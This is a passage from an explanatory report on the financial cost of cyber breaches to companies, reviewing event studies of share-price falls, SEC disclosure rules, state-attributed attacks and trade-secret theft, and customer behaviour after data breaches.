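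Unrelated news inside the window mostly adds noise, but it causes bias if companies time their breach announcements around other news. A company that announces a breach along with excellent quarterly results may see no fall in its share price, and one that announces a breach along with other bad news will seem to lose more from the breach than it did. Amir and colleagues checked for this and found that fewer than 8% of the attacks in their sample came to light on the day of an earnings announcement. Leaving out the three days around each earnings announcement gave similar results, as did leaving out share issues and dividend payments. This is decent evidence that the most common kinds of company news don't explain the results, at least in their sample.

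### Missing companies and missing studies

Michel and his co-authors included only 6% of the breaches they started with in their event study. Many of the rest hit organisations that have no share price, such as private companies, hospitals and public bodies.

Leaving out unlisted companies could bias the results in either direction. If they resemble small listed companies, they probably lose a larger percentage of their value than the published averages suggest, because a forensic investigation or a week of lost sales is a bigger burden for a small business. But unlisted companies have no public shareholders to sue them, which should make their losses smaller.

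Records of direct costs offer a partial check on event studies. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* describes Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events, in which the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000, about the size of a typical company's annual IT security budget. But such records leave out damage to reputation and lost future sales, which share prices might reflect.

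Missing studies are more likely to make losses look too large than too small. A researcher who finds no clear effect from breaches may struggle to publish the result, or may not write it up. Small samples make the overstatement worse. With 43 events and the typical spread of returns, an average fall has to reach about 1.2% to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published study of that size would report a fall of at least 1.2%, even if the true figure were 0.3%.

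The published averages somewhat fit the pattern that publication bias would produce, since the largest falls come from small samples. But researchers with small samples often pick major breaches, as Tosun did, which would produce the same pattern without publication bias. Journals have also published null results for two decades. Campbell and colleagues' overall average was not significant, and *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant fall either overall or for particular types of breach and company. Publication bias has probably inflated the early estimates somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between small and large studies.

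### Correlated returns and weak evidence

The usual standard error is calculated as if each breach were a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of breaches that happen at the same time. If technology shares have a bad week for some reason that the market index doesn't capture, every technology company breached that week will seem to have lost value because of its breach. This makes the average result look more reliable than it is, although it doesn't push the average consistently in one direction.

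Suppose a flaw in widely used software exposes 100 companies in the same week, and the abnormal returns of each have a standard deviation of 2% a day. Over three days the standard deviation is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%. If the companies' returns are independent, the standard error of the average is 3.5% ÷ √100, or about 0.35%. If they have an average correlation of r with one another, the standard error is larger by a factor of

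√(1 + (N − 1) × r).

With 100 companies and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 2.4 and the standard error rises to about 0.85%. An average fall of 0.8% would have been significant, at 2.3 standard errors from zero, but is now less than one standard error from zero. A correlation of 0.05 would be almost impossible to notice between any two companies, but its effect adds up across the 4,950 pairs that 100 companies form.

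The problem is much smaller when breaches are scattered over time, because only overlapping windows cover the same days. If the 776 news reports that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied were spread evenly over 11 years, each three-day window would overlap with only one or two others. A correlation of 0.05 would then raise the standard error by about 2%.

Maréchal and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to correct for correlated returns. They used software and then manual checks to find the first report of each genuine incident among 106,248 news headlines about cybercrime. This left 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Their headline figure, an average three-day return of −0.89%, is measured against each share's own usual return and makes no allowance for the market. Adjusting for the market and for company size and type changes the average to −0.74%.

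They also corrected for the extra volatility that breach news causes in share prices. Researchers often estimate the noise in a share price from its movements on ordinary days. This understates the noise after a breach, when one company's shares may drop 10% and another's barely move, so the standard error comes out too small.

Each correction's effect is clearest in a subset of 126 incidents, which had an average return of −0.84%. The test statistic is roughly the number of standard errors between the average and zero, so the usual threshold for statistical significance is about −2.

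| Correction | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| None | −2.58 |
| For correlated returns | −2.10 |
| For correlated returns and extra volatility | −1.23 |

Correlation between companies averaged only 0.012, so it weakened the result fairly little. The result stopped being significant when Maréchal and colleagues also allowed for extra volatility. They may have overcorrected for correlation, because the adjustment suits events that happen at the same time and their incidents were spread over almost nine years. Removing the correlation adjustment would change the final statistic to about −1.5, based on the published figures, which is still not significant.

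A statistically insignificant result can still reflect a real loss. The average return was still −0.84% after the corrections, and only its uncertainty had changed. A test statistic of −1.23 implies a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from a fall of about 2.2% to a gain of 0.5%. The data are as consistent with a loss of 1.7%, twice the estimate, as with no loss. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that cyber incidents do less systematic harm to companies' value than earlier researchers claimed, but their average loss is larger than those in most of the big studies, and 126 incidents are too few to settle the matter.

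Maréchal and colleagues tested 11 types of incident and found a significant effect only for data breaches, an average fall of 1.3%. The mean loss was $1.9 billion and the median was $105 million, the kind of gap that a few very large companies produce. In one of their two sets of estimates, the effect of data breaches was significant only at the 10% level, which about one type in ten would reach by chance even if none had an effect. Campbell and colleagues had already found that breaches of confidential data did the most harm, which makes the finding more believable.

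The average fall of 5.2% for health companies is much less certain. It seems to rest on about ten incidents, and its test statistic was only −1.6, so the plausible range runs from roughly a 12% fall to a 1% gain. A large effect would make sense, because patients' records are sensitive and American law protects them strictly. In the second set of estimates, the loss appeared only after data breaches, not after other kinds of incident.

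### Compulsory disclosure

Since December 2023, the United States has had something close to a law requiring companies to report every serious breach, which would seem to solve the problem of hidden breaches. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form that listed companies use to report major events to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

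The company makes that decision itself, and the four days run from then rather than from the discovery of the attack, but it may not put off deciding without good reason. It has to describe the incident and its likely effects in general terms. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, it doesn't have to reveal technical details such as how the attackers got in.

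A company can wait longer if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify 60 more. Any delay gives the news more time to leak, and the incidents that qualify are likely to be unusually serious.

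The SEC may rescind or narrow Item 1.05, its rule requiring companies to report material cyber incidents. Five American banking associations asked it to rescind the rule in May 2025, arguing that other attackers can learn from a public filing which companies are vulnerable, and that confirming serious damage gives a ransomware gang more leverage. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, opened a wider review of what companies must disclose. His *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) lists avoiding compulsory disclosure of immaterial information among the review's aims. The banking associations responded in April by asking the SEC to rescind the rule or narrow it considerably, according to freewritings.law, a legal blog. Companies were still reporting material incidents that autumn. Earnings Feed's *Astrana Health Reports Material Cybersecurity Incident* (2026)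 describes a healthcare company that judged an attack material on September 22 and filed its report within a day.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) is an event study of all 54 Item 1.05 reports filed up to November 2025, which came from 36 companies. It measures the change in each company's share price from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. The average change was −3.07%, about ten times the fall in the largest earlier studies. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49% on average, while those in larger companies gained 0.43%.

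Block's method leaves a good deal of doubt about these numbers. He used raw price changes without subtracting the market's movement. Share prices generally rose strongly in 2024 and 2025, so the true average fall may be slightly larger than 3.07%. He also counted every filing as a separate incident, although 15 of the companies filed two or three times. Companies must file an update when their first report lacked important information, so some of the 18 repeat filings probably concern an attack already reported. If there were only 36 independent events, with the same spread of returns, the average would be only about two standard errors from zero.

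The comparison between small and large companies has another weakness, because Block sorted them by their market value when he collected the data, for most of them months after the filing. A company whose shares had collapsed since the breach was therefore more likely to be in the small group. This exaggerates the gap between the groups, but probably doesn't explain all of its nearly eight percentage points.

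Even a perfect study of these filings would not measure the cost of an average breach, because the sample includes only incidents that companies judged important to investors. The average cost should therefore be larger than in a sample that includes minor incidents. Some serious incidents are missing too. In 2024 SEC staff told companies to use a separate, voluntary heading for incidents they had not judged material. Over the following two years, 29 companies reported a material incident and 50 used the voluntary heading, according to a law firm's count cited by American Banker.

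Some of those voluntary reports concern major attacks. In August 2026 the medical-device maker Boston Scientific discovered an attack that disrupted its operations worldwide and limited its ability to ship orders. It reported the attack the next day under the voluntary heading because it had not yet decided whether the effect was material, according to secwatch.observer's *Boston Scientific discloses cybersecurity incident disrupting global operations* (2026). A study limited to Item 1.05 would miss such an attack unless the company later filed under that item, and the study would then measure the share price from the later filing, after investors had already reacted.

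Compulsory disclosure probably reduces the selection problem without removing it. Amir and colleagues found that companies incorporated in states with strict notification laws withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% for other companies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The SEC had told companies to disclose material attacks as early as 2011, yet 47 attacks in their sample were still withheld or came to light too late. Item 1.05 adds a firm deadline, but it can't make a company report an intruder it hasn't noticed, and it doesn't apply to unlisted companies. If the SEC rescinds it, banks will still have to tell their regulators about serious attacks, but investors will depend more heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

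## Breaches attributed to states

When investors hear that a foreign government has hacked a company, they usually learn about the breach and its *attribution* at the same time, and they may also learn that the hackers took trade secrets rather than customer records. An attribution is a public finding or accusation that names who carried out an attack.

A breach leads to repair bills and lawsuits, and stolen designs or source code may create new competitors. How investors will react to the attacker's identity is harder to predict. They might blame a company less for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service, or they might suspect that such a capable intruder took more than the company has admitted.

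The cleanest test of how attribution affects share prices would use days when the attacker's name is the only news. Such days exist because attribution takes time. Investigators study the attack and then check the victim's account against other sources, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Cybersecurity*. The report lists 30 hacking campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to states and 30 attacks that it attributed to criminals.

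Few researchers have isolated the effect of attribution, perhaps because those lists contain too few companies. Suppose each of the 60 entries supplied one listed company, and the companies' three-day returns varied as much as those in the study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali. The standard error of the difference in average returns between state and criminal breaches would be about one percentage point. The averages would have to differ by about two points for the difference to be detectable, and two points is several times the average fall after a breach. The actual sample would be smaller, since some of the victims were government agencies.

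### Headlines that mention a state

The Council of Economic Advisers' 2018 event study came closest to breaking down share-price losses by attacker. The Council searched the Thomson Reuters newsfeed for reports of cyberattacks between January 2000 and January 2017 and found 290 attacks at 186 companies. It compared each company's return with the market's from the day of the news until seven days later. On average, the companies' returns were about 0.8 percentage points lower.

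| Type of event | Events | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | 5 | −6.32% |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 5 | −2.41% |
| Malware | 15 | −2.37% |
| Nation-state | 14 | −1.11% |
| Fraud | 56 | −0.69% |
| Breach of personal data | 35 | −0.56% |
| Other | 156 | −0.33% |

This table is weak evidence that state attacks cost shareholders twice as much as breaches of personal data, because of how the council sorted the events. It put each event in only one category. It first took out personal data breaches, destructive attacks, denial-of-service attacks, malware and thefts of intellectual property, then searched the remaining headlines for "nation-states" or for Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. A Chinese theft of designs would therefore count as intellectual property theft. The 14 nation-state events are mostly ones whose headlines gave little idea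 of what the hackers did, and a headline that mentions a country doesn't mean that the US government had blamed it.

The samples are also too small. The council's overall result implies that individual returns had a standard deviation of about 5.8 percentage points, which gives the average for 14 events a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 4% to a gain of 2%. The estimate for intellectual property theft is a little stronger, at about 2.4 standard errors from zero, but it comes from only five events, and one very large fall among them could account for most of it.

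### Stolen trade secrets

A *trade secret* is information, such as a manufacturing process or a price list, that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing one has been a federal crime in the United States since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Researchers can get a larger sample from the resulting court cases than from newspaper headlines.

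An early study by Carr and Gorman (2001) looked at 11 companies that had reported thefts under the act. According to *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021), the companies' shares had a statistically significant average abnormal return of −0.89% on the day of the news. The sample is very small, and the result depends on the choice of day, which is unusually difficult in these cases. When Searle and Vivian dated 12 similar cases by the first public mention of the theft, most of their dates fell within four days of those used previously, but three differed by at least 98 days.

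Searle and Vivian went through the federal criminal cases filed between 1996 and 2020 and found 103 thefts from companies with usable share prices. The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was between +0.17% and +0.28% over three days and between −0.05% and −0.15% over 11 days, depending on how they adjusted for the market. None of these figures was distinguishable from zero. If the shares varied about as much as those in other studies, the three-day result rules out an average fall of much more than 0.6%, but the 11-day result allows for a fall of about 1.5%.

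Most of the stolen secrets were worth little compared with the companies that owned them. Searle and Vivian collected valuations from court documents and sentencing records in 87 cases. The mean was about $95 million, but the geometric mean, which a few huge values affect much less, was $2.7 million. Losing $2.7 million would lower the value of a $10 billion company by about 0.03%, a drop too small for any event study to detect.

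In a criminal case, investors often hear about the theft because the authorities have caught a suspect, sometimes before the secret has reached a competitor, so the announcement mixes bad news with good. Other events also affect the share price. Apple's shares beat the market by 8% over the five days around a case in January 2019 because they were recovering from a warning about iPhone sales earlier that month.

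Searle and Vivian also compared thefts that would have benefited someone abroad with purely domestic ones. The average 11-day return was −0.30% for the foreign cases and +0.24% for the domestic ones. With a simpler market adjustment, the two averages were almost identical. This comparison is the closest thing to a large-sample test of foreign involvement, but it doesn't test state involvement, because many of the foreign beneficiaries were ordinary companies. With about 50 cases in each group, it could also have missed a true difference of two percentage points.

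In the seven cases where the accused thief was a company, the average 11-day share-price return was between −6.3% and −7.2%, compared with about +0.4% when the defendants were individuals. A rival company can use a stolen secret in its own products straight away, without having to find a buyer as an employee would. Shares also fell by about 2.4% when the secret was among the most valuable third, worth $12 million or more. These groups are small and were picked from a long list of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction.

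Other evidence also suggests that investors care who gets to use a secret. Li, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage*, studied 137 trade-secret lawsuits and found positive abnormal returns around favourable rulings and negative ones around unfavourable rulings. When a foreign intelligence service steals a company's secrets, the company may have no prospect of a favourable ruling.

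The German solar-panel maker SolarWorld seems to show how much value a company can lose after a state theft. In 2012, while SolarWorld was fighting a trade case against Chinese manufacturers, hackers took details of its cash flow, production costs and legal strategy. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking six American organisations, including SolarWorld subsidiaries. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that SolarWorld then lost 35% of its value relative to the market, or €178 million, within seven trading days.

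That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Its test statistic was −1.9, which implies a standard error of about 18 percentage points. SolarWorld's shares were so volatile that a swing of this size was not extremely unusual. The company had just restructured its debts, and the price of solar panels had collapsed. It filed for insolvency in 2017, and nobody can say how much the theft contributed.

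### Equifax, SolarWinds, Microsoft and F5

Single cases can't give an average, but they can show what investors knew when the price moved.

| Company and date of the news | Who was blamed, and when | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, September 2017 | Chinese military officers, in February 2020 | −41% against the market over seven trading days | Share sales by executives; calls for regulation |
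| SolarWinds, December 2020 | An unnamed state at once; Russia later | About −35% by the end of the month | A new chief executive; large share sales by its main owners |
| Microsoft, July 2023 | A group based in China, at once | A small rise the next day | A court win on its purchase of Activision |
| Microsoft, January 2024 | Russian state hackers, at once | About −0.8% against the market the next trading day | A general rise in technology shares |
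| F5, October 2025 | An unnamed state at once; press reports then pointed to China | About −10% the next day | Quarterly results 12 days after disclosure |

Of these cases, Equifax, the credit-reporting agency, had the longest gap between breach and attribution. Its shares fell 13.7% on the first trading day after it disclosed the breach, and Akyildirim and colleagues report a total fall of 33% by September 21. The council's figure of −41% is larger mainly because a CAR adds up daily percentages. Two falls of 20%, for example, add up to 40% but lower the price by only 36%. The test statistic of −15.8 indicates that the fall was far outside the normal variation in Equifax's share price. No government had named the hackers at that point.

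The most damaging facts about the Equifax breach were public long before the United States charged four Chinese military officers with it in February 2020. Equifax had agreed the previous summer to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by regulators and consumers. Its shares had taken about two years to return to their price before the breach was disclosed. They were above that price when the charges were announced, but the S&P 500 had risen by more than a third since the disclosure.

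The charges against the officers might have made Equifax's lapse look more forgivable, but it is hard to see how that could have saved the company money. Based on the council's estimate of how much the shares normally varied, any effect smaller than about 2% on the day would have been indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. Measuring over more days wouldn't help, because Equifax published its annual results two days later.

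The attack on Sony Pictures also became public before it was attributed to a state. Employees and the public learned of it on November 24, 2014, and the FBI blamed North Korea less than a month later, on December 19. The council reports that the share price of Sony, the studio's Japanese parent, rose during the attack. The studio brought in only 11% of Sony's revenue, and one early estimate put the damage at $41 million, about half a percent of the studio's annual sales, so there was hardly any loss for an attribution to reduce.

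When SolarWinds disclosed its breach in December 2020, it also said that a nation-state was probably responsible. Hackers had planted malicious code in updates to Orion, the company's network-management software, and thousands of customers had installed them. American agencies said in January 2021 that the hackers were likely Russian, and in April the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

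The SEC later calculated that SolarWinds shares fell about 25% in two days and 35% by the end of December. The S&P 500 rose slightly over the same period, so the loss relative to the market was slightly larger, at more than $2.5 billion. The price was still far below its old level seven months later, when SolarWinds split into two companies and its share price could no longer be compared directly with earlier prices.

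The size of the fall probably depended more on what the hackers did than on who they were. SolarWinds' business depends on customers trusting its software inside their networks, and the attackers had used that software to break into those networks. The company had also announced a new chief executive days before, and its two largest shareholders had sold about $280 million of shares. Suspicions about that sale may have made the reaction worse.

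Microsoft suffered no comparable penalty for its breaches. In July 2023 it announced that hackers based in China had read the email of about 25 organisations, including US government departments. The same day, a judge refused to block its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and its shares rose. On a Friday evening in January 2024 it disclosed that Russian state hackers had been reading its senior leaders' email. Its shares fell by about half a percent on the Monday while the market rose slightly, and two days later its value passed $3 trillion for the first time.

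Investors could have cared a lot about the breach without any detectable effect on the share price. An abnormal return of −0.8% on a company of Microsoft's size is more than $20 billion. But such a share often moves by 1% against the market for no obvious reason, so a loss would have to reach something like $60 billion to stand out on a single day. For the largest companies, the lack of a clear fall in the share price rules out little more than a catastrophic loss.

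F5, which makes equipment and software that manage and protect network traffic, is small enough for a loss from a breach to be noticeable. In August 2025, it discovered that a state-backed intruder had long had access to the systems where F5 develops its main product, BIG-IP. The intruder had copied some of the source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The US Department of Justice let F5 delay its disclosure until October 15 under the national-security exception to the SEC's reporting rule.

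F5's shares fell about 10% the following day, cutting its market value by nearly $2 billion. By then press reports were linking the attack to China, so the effects of the breach, the stolen code and the suspected culprit on the share price cannot be separated.

Later results help show whether the reaction was reasonable. On October 27, F5 forecast revenue growth of 0% to 4% for the coming financial year, down from 10% in the year just ended, and warned that customers might delay purchases because of the breach. On annual revenue of about $3.1 billion, the slowdown amounts to between $190 million and $310 million. Even if the breach caused all of it, one bad year would not justify a $2 billion loss. Investors must have feared that customers would stay away for longer, or that hackers would use the stolen information against them. In January 2026, F5 raised its forecast above the October range,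 which suggests that investors were too pessimistic about at least how long customers would stay away.

### Does blaming a state excuse the victim?

Companies that disclose a state attack tend to stress how sophisticated the attackers were. If an intelligence service could have broken into almost any company, the breach reveals little about how careful the victim was. Investors should then expect fewer lost customers and smaller legal penalties than after an amateur's break-in.

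SolarWinds and F5 both blamed a state in their first announcements, and their shares still fell heavily, so naming a state doesn't reliably protect a company's share price. It may still help, because the shares might have fallen even further if the attackers had been amateurs.

The larger samples don't show whether investors penalize companies less for breaches attributed to states either. In the council's sample, average returns were 0.55 points lower for nation-state events than for breaches of personal data, the opposite of what a smaller penalty would produce, but the difference is less than a third of its standard error. In Searle and Vivian's sample, foreign involvement made no clear difference.

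Whether a state's involvement excuses a company also depends on how the attackers got in, and in these cases they often exploited basic security failures. The hackers entered Equifax through a flaw for which a fix had been available for about two months. The Russian group got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the separate 2023 breach. An intelligence service capable of sophisticated attacks has no reason to use them when simple ones work. Investors who understand this should give little weight to a state's involvement until they know how the attackers got in.

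Regulators have not treated an attack by a state as a defence in itself. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023, accusing it of misleading investors about its security before the Russian attack and about the attack itself. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but by then the company had paid years of legal costs.

Attribution to a state can add to the victim's private cost, because insurance policies often exclude acts of war. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, which several governments attributed to Russia. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a warlike act. Merck won in the New Jersey courts and settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024. The insurance market Lloyd's of London now requires its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks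 from standalone cyber policies.

### American Superconductor

The theft of secrets from American Superconductor (AMSC) caused the kind of harm people fear from such thefts. AMSC supplied electrical systems and control software for wind turbines, and got about three-quarters of its revenue from Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker. In 2011, after relations between the two companies had begun to deteriorate, Sinovel paid an AMSC employee for the source code that controlled the turbines and used it in its own turbines. One of the conspirators wrote that if the plan worked, "Sinovel can separate from AMSC".

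By March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC $100 million and had contracts to buy another $700 million of goods and services. In April it stopped accepting deliveries. When AMSC reported this, its shares fell by about 42% in a day, months before investors heard about any theft.

Searle and Vivian date the news of the theft to September 14 and calculate a CAR of −22% over five days and −15% over 11 days. AMSC's fall is one of the largest in their sample. The case is also one of seven in which the defendant was a company, and the average fall for the other six is still about 5% or 6%.

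An event study centred on September misses the larger fall in April, when investors reacted to news of a lost customer. The same thing can happen whenever a thief uses a secret before the owner discovers the theft. Investors mark down the shares when sales fall, and the later announcement of the theft explains a loss already reflected in the share price.

The US Department of Justice blamed the theft for the loss of more than $1 billion of shareholders' money and almost 700 jobs, which probably overstates the theft's effect. Sinovel might have cut its orders anyway, since the relationship was failing and Chinese manufacturers had built more turbines than they could sell. But having AMSC's software let Sinovel leave without finding another supplier. A US court convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about 6% of the shareholders' loss the department claimed.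 AMSC's shares had not returned to their early 2011 level a decade later.

The theft was so expensive for AMSC because the company depended on one customer, Sinovel, which was also the thief, and the stolen code replaced the product Sinovel had been buying. Few thefts have all these features. The private cost was large enough to give any company in AMSC's position a strong reason to protect its code. Part of that cost was a transfer to Sinovel, which no longer had to pay for software it could copy.

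### Secrets that a state uses quietly

When a state steals the same kind of code for other purposes, the code's owner might lose almost nothing. An intelligence service may want to find flaws it can use to spy on the software's users. The harm falls on those users, and the owner keeps its sales unless someone traces the spying back to the theft. A military may copy a weapons component that the owner could never have sold to that country. The thief also has a reason to keep the secret from everyone else, as Searle and Vivian point out, so a theft doesn't always destroy the owner's advantage over its other competitors.

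Even when the state passes the secret to a domestic company, the effect on the owner can be slow and hard to recognise. Suppose a rival will use a stolen design to take business worth $100 million in profit, starting with a single large contract five years from now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is worth about $62 million today. If investors hear about the theft and see a one-in-four chance that it will lead to a competing product, they should mark the company down by about $16 million, which is 0.03% of the value of a $50 billion company.

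Investors often never hear about the theft of trade secrets, because the owners have the same reasons to keep quiet as other breached companies. That makes the total damage hard to estimate. Passman (2014), who headed a non-profit that advised companies on protecting trade secrets, told a US Senate committee that trade-secret theft costs advanced economies between 1% and 3% of GDP. That figure deserves little weight, because it comes partly from data on other kinds of crime, such as fraud and copyright theft.

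Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, tried to measure the slow damage directly. They collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American companies, excluding thefts of customer data alone, and could link 79% of the attempts to China. They compared the targeted companies with others in the same industry, starting from the year the spying began rather than the year it became public.

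Within five years, companies that had lost secrets had about 40% less revenue than expected from the comparison. Their spending on research and development fell by a similar amount, though more gradually. Kao and Tadepalli found lasting falls in share returns both after the spying began and after it became public. Investors can't react to a theft they don't know about, so the earlier fall presumably reflects lost business.

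Kao and Tadepalli tested whether these companies' revenue would have fallen by 40% even without the thefts. They looked at 38 of their cases in which the theft failed, usually because someone caught the culprit before the information got out. At the paint company Valspar, for instance, the FBI arrested a technical director before he could take secrets to his new employer in Shanghai. Companies that faced failed attempts did not lose revenue, and the difference from the successful cases was statistically significant. The difference in research spending was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

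The check is imperfect because a company that fails to stop a spy may be badly run in other ways, and badly run companies tend to lose sales. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge this, and they found no significant differences between the two groups before the spying. But there were so few failed attempts at listed companies that they could have missed a fairly large difference.

A 40% fall in revenue also seems too large given the value of what the thieves took. The most frequent victims in Searle and Vivian's court cases include very large companies such as General Electric and DuPont, and half or more of the secrets were probably worth only a few million dollars. A theft like that can't have cost General Electric 40% of its revenue. Both companies have shrunk a great deal since the 1990s by selling or splitting up their businesses. Kao and Tadepalli draw on many of the same prosecutions, so such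 restructurings could have inflated their estimate. But they found that the fall in revenue came entirely from cases in which the victims claimed above-average damages, as one would expect if the thefts caused it. The true effect of a serious theft may well be large even if 40% is too high.

That can be consistent with a share-price reaction of almost zero partly because the two studies start measuring at different times. As at AMSC, the share price may already reflect much of the loss when investors hear about the theft. A small fall on the day of the news is therefore poor evidence of the total cost of a stolen secret, though it is still decent evidence of the cost of the theft becoming public.

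Whoever used the stolen secrets should have gained some of what the victims lost. Kao and Tadepalli looked for those gains in trade data and had trouble finding them. In the targeted industries, American exports fell by about 40% over ten years and worldwide exports by about 10%, while China's share of the world market did not clearly rise. If these estimates are right, spying destroys value as well as transferring it. They are less certain than the results for individual companies, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed.

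Kao and Tadepalli can study only thefts that someone detected and made public. They expect the total damage to be larger than their estimate, since undetected thefts add to it. But the average theft could do much less harm than the ones they studied, because prosecutors choose important cases and a company is more likely to discover a theft when a copy of its product turns up on the market, which does not happen when a state takes a secret for its intelligence value.

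The victims hardly seem to have changed their behaviour. After a theft they kept filing patents with foreign inventors and operating in the same countries, and they said almost nothing about espionage when discussing results with investors. Kao and Tadepalli find this puzzling, given the size of the losses. They did not measure security spending, which the companies may have increased without mentioning it. But a manager who blames falling sales on ordinary competition has no reason to spend more on keeping spies out.

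## Customers, sales and company accounts after a breach

Customers usually find out when a company loses their data, because many laws require the company to tell them. Many customers say they would leave a company after a breach, but far fewer do.

### What customers say and what they do

In a survey by the security company RSA, nearly seven in ten internet users in the United States and Western Europe said that they had boycotted, or would boycott, a company that repeatedly failed to protect their data, according to eMarketer's *Loss of Consumer Trust Can Be Costly*. This is weak evidence of lost sales, because it combines people who have left a company with people who only say they would.

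Surveys suggest that patients are more likely to say they would want to leave a healthcare provider after a breach than to actually leave. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) cites a 2012 survey by the research company Ponemon in which 57% of respondents said they would want another provider if theirs lost their medical records. In later Ponemon surveys, 71% said they had rarely left a provider after a breach. Of these, 67% said it was too difficult to find a comparable provider, and 61% thought that breaches affected most providers and were unavoidable.

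The first of those reasons is a *switching cost*, meaning the money, time and trouble of moving to a competitor. The second would keep customers from leaving even if switching were free, since there is little point in moving to a company that looks just as insecure. Low churn therefore shows that the company loses little business from a breach, but not that customers are indifferent to it.

Purchase records are better evidence than surveys, but sales change for many reasons, so researchers need a comparison group. In a *difference-in-differences* study, they measure the change among customers affected by the breach and subtract the change among similar customers who were unaffected. If affected customers spend 8% less than before and the others spend 5% less, the estimated effect of the breach is a drop of 3 percentage points.

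In *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) compared a single retailer's customers whose information hackers had taken with its other customers. The affected customers cut their spending significantly relative to the others, though the cut was smaller among those who had shopped there most. Customers also moved from the breached sales channel to the retailer's other channels, so the retailer kept some of the business.

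The method can understate the retailer's total loss, because customers whose data was safe also heard about the breach. If the 5% fall in the example above were also a reaction to the breach, the true effect on victims would be an 8% fall, and sales to the retailer's other customers would have fallen because of the breach too.

Customers' reactions seem to fade quickly. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, studied a breach at an Indian food-delivery platform that exposed names, email addresses and passwords but no payment details. Digital payments immediately fell by 9% relative to cash payments, but the gap disappeared within three months. The initial fall overstates the lost business, because people who switched to cash were still customers. Few people left the platform, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer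 had even weaker effects.

Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examines company-wide revenue after a breach in the hotel industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records. Revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. A dip that short has a limited effect on a year's accounts. For example, a 5% drop lasting two months would reduce annual revenue by less than 1%.

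People may also keep using a service they trust less. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, surveyed 380 users before and after Facebook used a web page to tell people whether their data was involved. Victims lost more trust than other users and became less willing to stay, but the differences were small, and six months later the differences had disappeared among the 183 people who answered again. As in the retail study, the comparison leaves out any reaction that victims and non-victims shared.

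Schlackl and his co-authors then asked 653 people to imagine a similar breach. Those who felt torn between disliking the platform and being unable to leave it ended up with a better opinion of it, perhaps because people stuck with a service persuade themselves that it isn't so bad. This explains only part of the pattern, since opinions recovered more over time among people who did not feel torn. The University of Arkansas's Walton College warns companies in a summary, *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, that customers may stay because of high switching costs rather than renewed confidence.

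Kwon and Johnson tested whether patients react more strongly to a hospital breach when they can go elsewhere. They matched American hospitals that had suffered a breach with similar ones that had not, for a sample of 761, and compared patient numbers in the 12 months before and after. A single breach had no significant effect. Hospitals with more breaches over the previous three years lost patients, but only if they had a moderate share of the local market, which Kwon and Johnson take as a sign of real competition.

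Neither result is very reliable. The estimate for a single breach is so imprecise that admissions could have fallen by almost a fifth without the test detecting it. The estimate for repeated breaches is implausibly large, implying that each additional breach cut admissions by about 46%, and by more than 60% in competitive markets. Hospitals rarely lose half their patients over data security, so something else probably distorts the figures, such as mergers, closures or changes in how hospitals report their numbers.

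It is still plausible that competition matters. In another study, Ke, Wang and Foutz used location data to follow people after medical breaches and found that some patients changed provider, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers*.

### Sales growth and credit ratings

Studies of existing customers leave out people who would have signed up but chose a competitor. Company accounts reflect sales to both groups, as well as the cost of repairs and compensation.

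*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of company accounts. It covers 307 attacks on 224 listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. In every case an outsider broke in electronically and took personal information, and in 74% of cases this included financial information such as card details or Social Security numbers. Limiting the sample to thefts of personal data reduces the problem of hidden breaches, because state laws require companies to notify the people affected.

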